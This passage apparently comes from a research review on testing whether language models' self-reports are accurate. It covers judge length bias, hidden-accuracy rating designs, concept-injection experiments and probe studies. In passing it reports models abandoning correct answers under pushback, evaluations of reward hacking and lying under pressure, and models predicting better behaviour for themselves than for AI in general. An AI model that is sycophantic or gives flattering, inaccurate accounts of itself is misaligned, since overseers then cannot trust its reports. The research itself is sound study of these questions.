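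Model judges were the least affected by length, and on 450 answers they agreed closely with each of four human annotators (kappa between .80 and .85). This is good evidence for using judges on short factual answers that can be compared with a reference answer, but weaker evidence for using them on introspection, where there is often no reference answer. Santilli and colleagues suspect that vocabulary or writing style could be a shared bias when a judge marks answers in which a model states its own uncertainty, which is close to what an introspection study does.

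Introspection scores could easily correlate with accuracy only because both are related to length. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate .50 with the length of a report, and that the accuracy measure correlates .40 with length. Even if the scores and the accuracy measure have nothing else in common, they will correlate .50 × .40 = .20. With 300 independent reports, the 95% confidence interval would run from .09 to .31, and the judge would seem to have some validity.

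An accuracy measure can unintentionally depend on report length. For example, researchers might count a report as accurate if any of its claims matches the model's behaviour. If each claim has a 30% chance of matching by luck, a report with one claim passes 30% of the time, and a report with five independent claims passes 83% of the time. Scoring one claim per report, chosen before anyone sees the behavioural results, avoids this. Researchers can also apply the rewriting test to the accuracy measure. If adding words but no claims to a report changes its accuracy score, the measure itself has a length bias.

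## Checking ratings against facts about the model

Researchers can test introspection ratings more directly if they have an accuracy measure that doesn't depend on length or style. They can give raters self-reports of known accuracy, without telling them which are accurate, and check whether the accurate ones get higher scores. Neither good agreement between raters nor scores that hold up in a rewriting test can show that ratings track accuracy, because those checks don't involve any facts about the model.

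### Hiding the answers from the raters

The comparison has four steps:

1. Collect reports that each make one checkable claim, such as "I would keep a correct answer if you disagreed with it."
2. Find the right answer without using the report, for example by running 100 conversations in which the user disagrees.
3. Have people and model judges score the reports for self-knowledge, without the record or the model's name.
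4. Predict accuracy from length and unjustified hedging, then add the ratings and see how much the prediction improves.

The fourth step can change the result a lot. In a constructed example, ratings correlate .30 with accuracy and .50 with length, and accuracy correlates .40 with length. Length alone explains 16% of the variance in accuracy. With the ratings added, the share explained is:

R² = (.30² + .40² − 2 × .30 × .40 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .173

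The ratings therefore add only 1.3 percentage points to what a word count provides. A study would need nearly 500 independent reports for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement.

Matched pairs are easier to interpret. Each pair has an accurate and an inaccurate report of similar length on the same question, and the rater chooses the one that shows more self-knowledge. A rater who guessed would be right about half the time. If a rater chose the accurate report in 56% of 200 pairs, the 95% interval would run from 49% to 63%, so the result would be consistent with guessing.

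The comparison needs self-reports that are checked for accuracy and also rated for how introspective they seem, by a rater who doesn't know the right answers. Several well-known studies meet only part of this requirement. Berg and colleagues had ratings of self-awareness but no way to check the reports. Binder and colleagues measured accuracy, as did Blandfort and Pawar, but neither study had ratings of how introspective the answers seemed. Lindsey's judge knew the right answer, so its grades can't show what a rater without the answer would have thought. Contreras had self-reports and ratings for the same models, but the ratings were of everyday answers.

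Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) collected suitable reports in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They asked models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour and checked the answers against what the models did. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a coding problem would call a built-in function such as "max". It explained that a manual comparison was possible but that "max" was the usual choice. Only one of its five sampled solutions called such a function. Five is a small sample, but a true rate of 92% would almost never produce this result. The explanation is specific and well written, so a rater who hadn't seen the solutions could easily give it a high score.

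Zeng and colleagues also correct for base rates, as a study of ratings would have to. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. They therefore compare each model with a simple predictor that uses only the overall distribution of that model's behaviour. Without this correction, raters who prefer reports of stable behaviour would seem good at recognising self-knowledge.

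### Accurate reports that aren't about the self

A model can also give an accurate report by relying on general information about AI assistants. If most assistants give way when a user insists on a wrong answer, a model can use that pattern to predict its own behavior correctly, without any information specific to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar designed their September 2026 study to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Their nine behavioural evaluations covered sycophancy, demographic bias, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), lying under pressure and other behaviours. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

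Each evaluation has many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject when given only a description of the situation. These predictions don't distinguish riskier subjects from safer ones, so they counted as a correlation of zero.

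The control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". These are the average correlations over models and evaluations:

| Information given | Model predicting itself | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the situation | .04 | Same question about AI agents in general: .16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | .19 | Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record: .28 |
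| The exact test questions | .24 | Same question about AI agents in general: .28 |
| The exact test questions | .24 | Average of other models' predictions about themselves: .35 |

Models predicted better when given more information, but not when asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. With the exact test questions, the paired difference between the two kinds of prediction (self minus general) was −.03, with a 95% interval from −.10 to .03. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, though the interval for that difference (−.12 to .17) does not rule out a modest improvement.

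The .35 in the table exaggerates how much better other models did, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise. Comparing one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time is fairer. A model's answers correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour, so very little in them applied only to the model giving them.

For some evaluations, there was also little self-knowledge to have. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

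specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. If r_pool were .88 and c were .90, the share would be .04. That is about what they found for capability, where the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so failing to find self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that it is absent. The same failure is stronger evidence for the agents' compliance with policies, where the share reached about .97, although the models had to predict a long interaction after seeing only its opening.

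The predictions may still contain a small amount of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, the predictions made with the exact questions still correlated at .12 with the model's own behaviour (interval .05 to .20). Blandfort and Pawar call such a remaining correlation necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge, because a model might just interpret the test questions differently from the other models.

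Naming the model as the subject did have one clear effect. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves .15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. This result gives the most reason to doubt confident reports of good behaviour, such as "I would hold my ground", which raters could easily mistake for signs that a model knows its own character.

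The hidden-accuracy comparison needs a version of the same control. A rater who knows a lot about AI assistants could recognise accurate reports because their claims are plausible for any assistant. Researchers should therefore check each report against the behaviour of both the model that wrote it and other models. If the ratings predict both kinds of accuracy equally well, the raters are detecting general knowledge of AI rather than introspection.

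### Studies that found an advantage

Three studies with more positive results asked different questions. Binder and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of single responses, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, and found that Llama predicted its own responses better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. Before being trained to predict themselves, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of questions it had not seen in training.

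General knowledge of AI would have helped both GPT-4o and Llama, so it can't easily explain Llama's advantage. In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model. Its predictions about itself then followed its new behaviour, which is harder to explain if the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

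Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between two models. A model might predict itself better than another model does because the same tendencies produce both of its answers. In their tests on grammar, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage, according to the summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. A better outside predictor would therefore be a very similar model, such as another version from the same training run.

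Blandfort and Pawar suggest another reason for the different results. The first word of a response depends on computations made while the model reads the prompt, so training can teach the model to report them. No single one of those computations represents how often the model gives way to users across a whole subject. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before training.

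*Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026) reports that, without special training, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). The tasks included predicting the word at a given position in a response, predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma and identifying which of five similar questions had produced a response. The researchers chose tasks on which models tended to give different answers, so guessing from how AI models behave in general would help less than on a test where all models struggle with the same items.

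The comparison is weaker than the one with GPT-4o, because the other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting. Asking GPT-4o for the fourth word of a Qwen response is a difficult test of its knowledge of Qwen. Qwen can get the answer by starting to compute its usual response, which may count as privileged access but doesn't require broader knowledge of itself. Adding the question about AI agents in general would be useful, especially for the ethical dilemmas.

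Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a model's self-reports change along with its behaviour. They varied settings such as the temperature and the system prompt, and asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated .40 with behaviour on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the usual range for studies of people. Answers to broad personality questions barely predicted behaviour.

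When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations instead of one, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. The correlation for honesty, measured by how well models handled their confidence in answers, fell less, from .67 to .53. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (r = .59), but their behaviour was not (r = −.02). The questions seem to have changed what the models did next. A model that has just evaluated a policy of agreeing with others may start to follow it, and its self-report will then look accurate. Studies of ratings should therefore measure behaviour in a new conversation. The honesty result holds when behaviour is measured this way, but it can't show whether the reports were specific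 to each model, because the models weren't asked about AI agents in general.

Later work on training hasn't settled the matter. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers about their own behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to new kinds of question. A trained Qwen model still predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but a comparison between Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS showed an advantage for self-prediction. The predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

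### Internal states read by probes

Some researchers use a linear probe to check reports about a current state, such as "I'm interested in this conversation", because these can't be checked against behaviour. They record a model's activations while it writes, for example, happy and sad text, and find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. They then use the position of later activations along that direction as a measure of the state.

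The first version of *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) compared probes with numerical self-reports. Small open-weight models had 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning. After each turn, Martorell asked the model, in a separate question, to rate a state from 0 to 9. The models often gave the same number every time, so Martorell averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, its rating is 7.4.

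For the main model, Llama 3.2 3B, these ratings had rank correlations of .40 to .76 with the probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The probes explained up to about 93% of the variance in one rating from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports are a viable tool for tracking emotional states.

The current version, by Martorell and Bianchi, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers the same four states in eight models, for 32 combinations of model and state. In the combinations with a significant relationship, ratings explained 2.0% of the variance in the state before the question and 13.6% after it (equivalent to correlations of about .14 and .37). Asking the question changed the state, and the ratings mostly reflected the changed state. Even the 13.6% may be too high, because after the question the probe reads the same computation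 that produces the rating and could be picking up the rating itself.

The earlier version also compared ratings with the state before the question, so timing can't fully explain the change in results. The two versions used different statistical analyses and sets of models. The earlier correlations may also have been higher because ratings and states both drifted as the conversations went on, but this is a guess.

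The ratings also failed to separate the states. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases, and choosing one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. The ratings therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, with the four states as traits and the rating and the probe as methods. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of .23 with one another, compared with −.10 for the states as probed before the question. This suggests that the ratings shared something that the states did not, much like a halo effect in a model's ratings of itself.

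Martorell and Bianchi also asked the model to rate the user, to check whose state it was reporting. Its self-ratings were related to its ratings of the user almost as strongly as to its ratings of "the assistant", and for focus the relation to the user ratings was stronger. Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state being rated. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models could differ.

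The self-reports have some causal connection to the internal states. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the ratings moved as expected. So a report can depend on an internal state and still be a poor measure of the state it names. Martorell and Bianchi now advise against using a self-report to measure a state unless someone has shown that it tracks that state as it was before the question was asked.

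Probes need another control, because a model may work out the right answer from the text. Singh and colleagues examined an experiment in which models read sentences about everyday acts, some of them unethical, and learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. The models predicted the labels well. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, the probe still defined a direction in the activations, but the models could hardly predict labels derived from it. For another set of labels, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models.

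For affective states, a similar control would be a second model that reads the same conversation and estimates the first model's probe score. If its estimates are as accurate as the first model's self-reports, the accuracy of those reports is not evidence of privileged access. Raters in a hidden-accuracy study should not see the conversation, because they could make the same inference from it.

### Planted states

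Researchers can be most certain of the correct answer when they deliberately change the model's internal state. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey added the resulting pattern to Claude's activations while Claude answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. Adding the pattern about two thirds of the way through the model's layers worked best.

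The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, passed an answer only if it made sense, named the injected concept and reported the injection before using the concept's word. These rules exclude answers like "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," which the model gave when "ocean" was injected. They also exclude a case where the model used the word "amphitheaters" in an otherwise normal sentence and only then noticed that this was odd, which it could have inferred from its own output. Strong injections often produced garbled text, which fails the requirement to make sense.

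Lindsey also checked whether the injections made Claude more likely to say yes in general. Injecting the same patterns did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The wording of the main question did affect Claude's answers. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether anything unusual was happening, Claude said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

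These experiments could provide reports for a hidden-accuracy study, but the reports would have to be chosen carefully. Suppose a study uses 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and the model claims a detection in 20 of the injection trials and none of the others, which is close to what Lindsey found for Claude Opus 4.1. If the model names the right concept each time, all 20 claims are accurate. Of the 180 denials, 100 are accurate and 80 are not. A judge that gives every claimed detection a 5 and every denial a 1 would produce scores that correlate at .27 with accuracy, even though it uses no information about the trials beyond whether the model claimed a detection.

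The raters should therefore compare correct claims of detection with incorrect ones. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals made many false claims, which could serve as the incorrect ones. But a rater could learn to recognize false claims just by the words in them. One of these versions most often named "apple" and "elephant" in its false claims, and a rater who noticed this could start marking down any answer about apples. The ratings would then predict accuracy, but only for that model.

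The injections are also open to a different interpretation, because "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are always true or false together in trials with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues (May 2026) separated the two claims with a third condition, "gaslight", in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations.

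Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern: they made few false claims in normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. They also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When the researchers added an option to report a manipulated prompt, the models still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial. Llama's answers were near chance, with a preference for reporting an injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed when it had all three options.

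This is good evidence that these models were not detecting injections in particular, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing whether a strange one came from the prompt or from an experimenter. They also couldn't test the Claude models from the original experiment. Naming the concept goes beyond detecting that something is odd, but Lederman and Mahowald, whose work they cite, found that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying its content.

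The answer key has to record the fact that each claim is about. In a gaslight trial, a key that only records whether there was an injection would mark both "something is pulling me towards this topic" and "someone has altered my activations" as false, although only the second is.

Asking where an injection occurred avoids part of the problem. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, changed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Every trial had an injection, so a general sense that something was wrong would not be enough to answer, and the text contained no clue. When the injection was at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when the injection was seven layers into the model.

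However, a simple linear probe found the right sentence 99.1% of the time from the activations at the point where the model gave its answer. A probe reached 37.2% even before the model had any training. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a correct answer need not involve wider access to the model's computations. They don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. Still, a rater who gave the correct answers a high score for "self-awareness" would credit the model with much more than the task requires.

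*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) tests something closer to ordinary self-description. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random hidden preferences about five features, including noise and price. The researchers then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature, which they had never trained it to report.

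Early in training, the model's choices already correlated .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only about .25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to .92 and .83. General knowledge of AI assistants, or of washing machines, couldn't have made the later reports this accurate, because the preferences were random. The design therefore already includes the control that Blandfort and Pawar had to add.

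The researchers then made 32 pairs of models with small sets of added weights. In each pair, both models made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. Average similarity was .34 for the accurate models and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 with an interval from .16 to .36. This measure doesn't require anyone to read the reports.

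This check works better for groups of models than for single models. The standard deviations were .26 and .10, so if the values were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate model would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices. It's also debatable how far the reports are about the model itself. Qwen may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, as it might learn a fact about any character, and used that fact both to choose and to report.

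Even so, these pairs may be the best available material for testing raters. The original reports were only lists of numbers, but researchers could ask each model to explain its choices in a short paragraph. Both models in a pair come from the same base model and make similar choices, so their explanations should differ less in style than those of Claude and Llama. A rater would read the two paragraphs and pick the one that shows more self-knowledge, and researchers would check that answer against the models' recorded choices.
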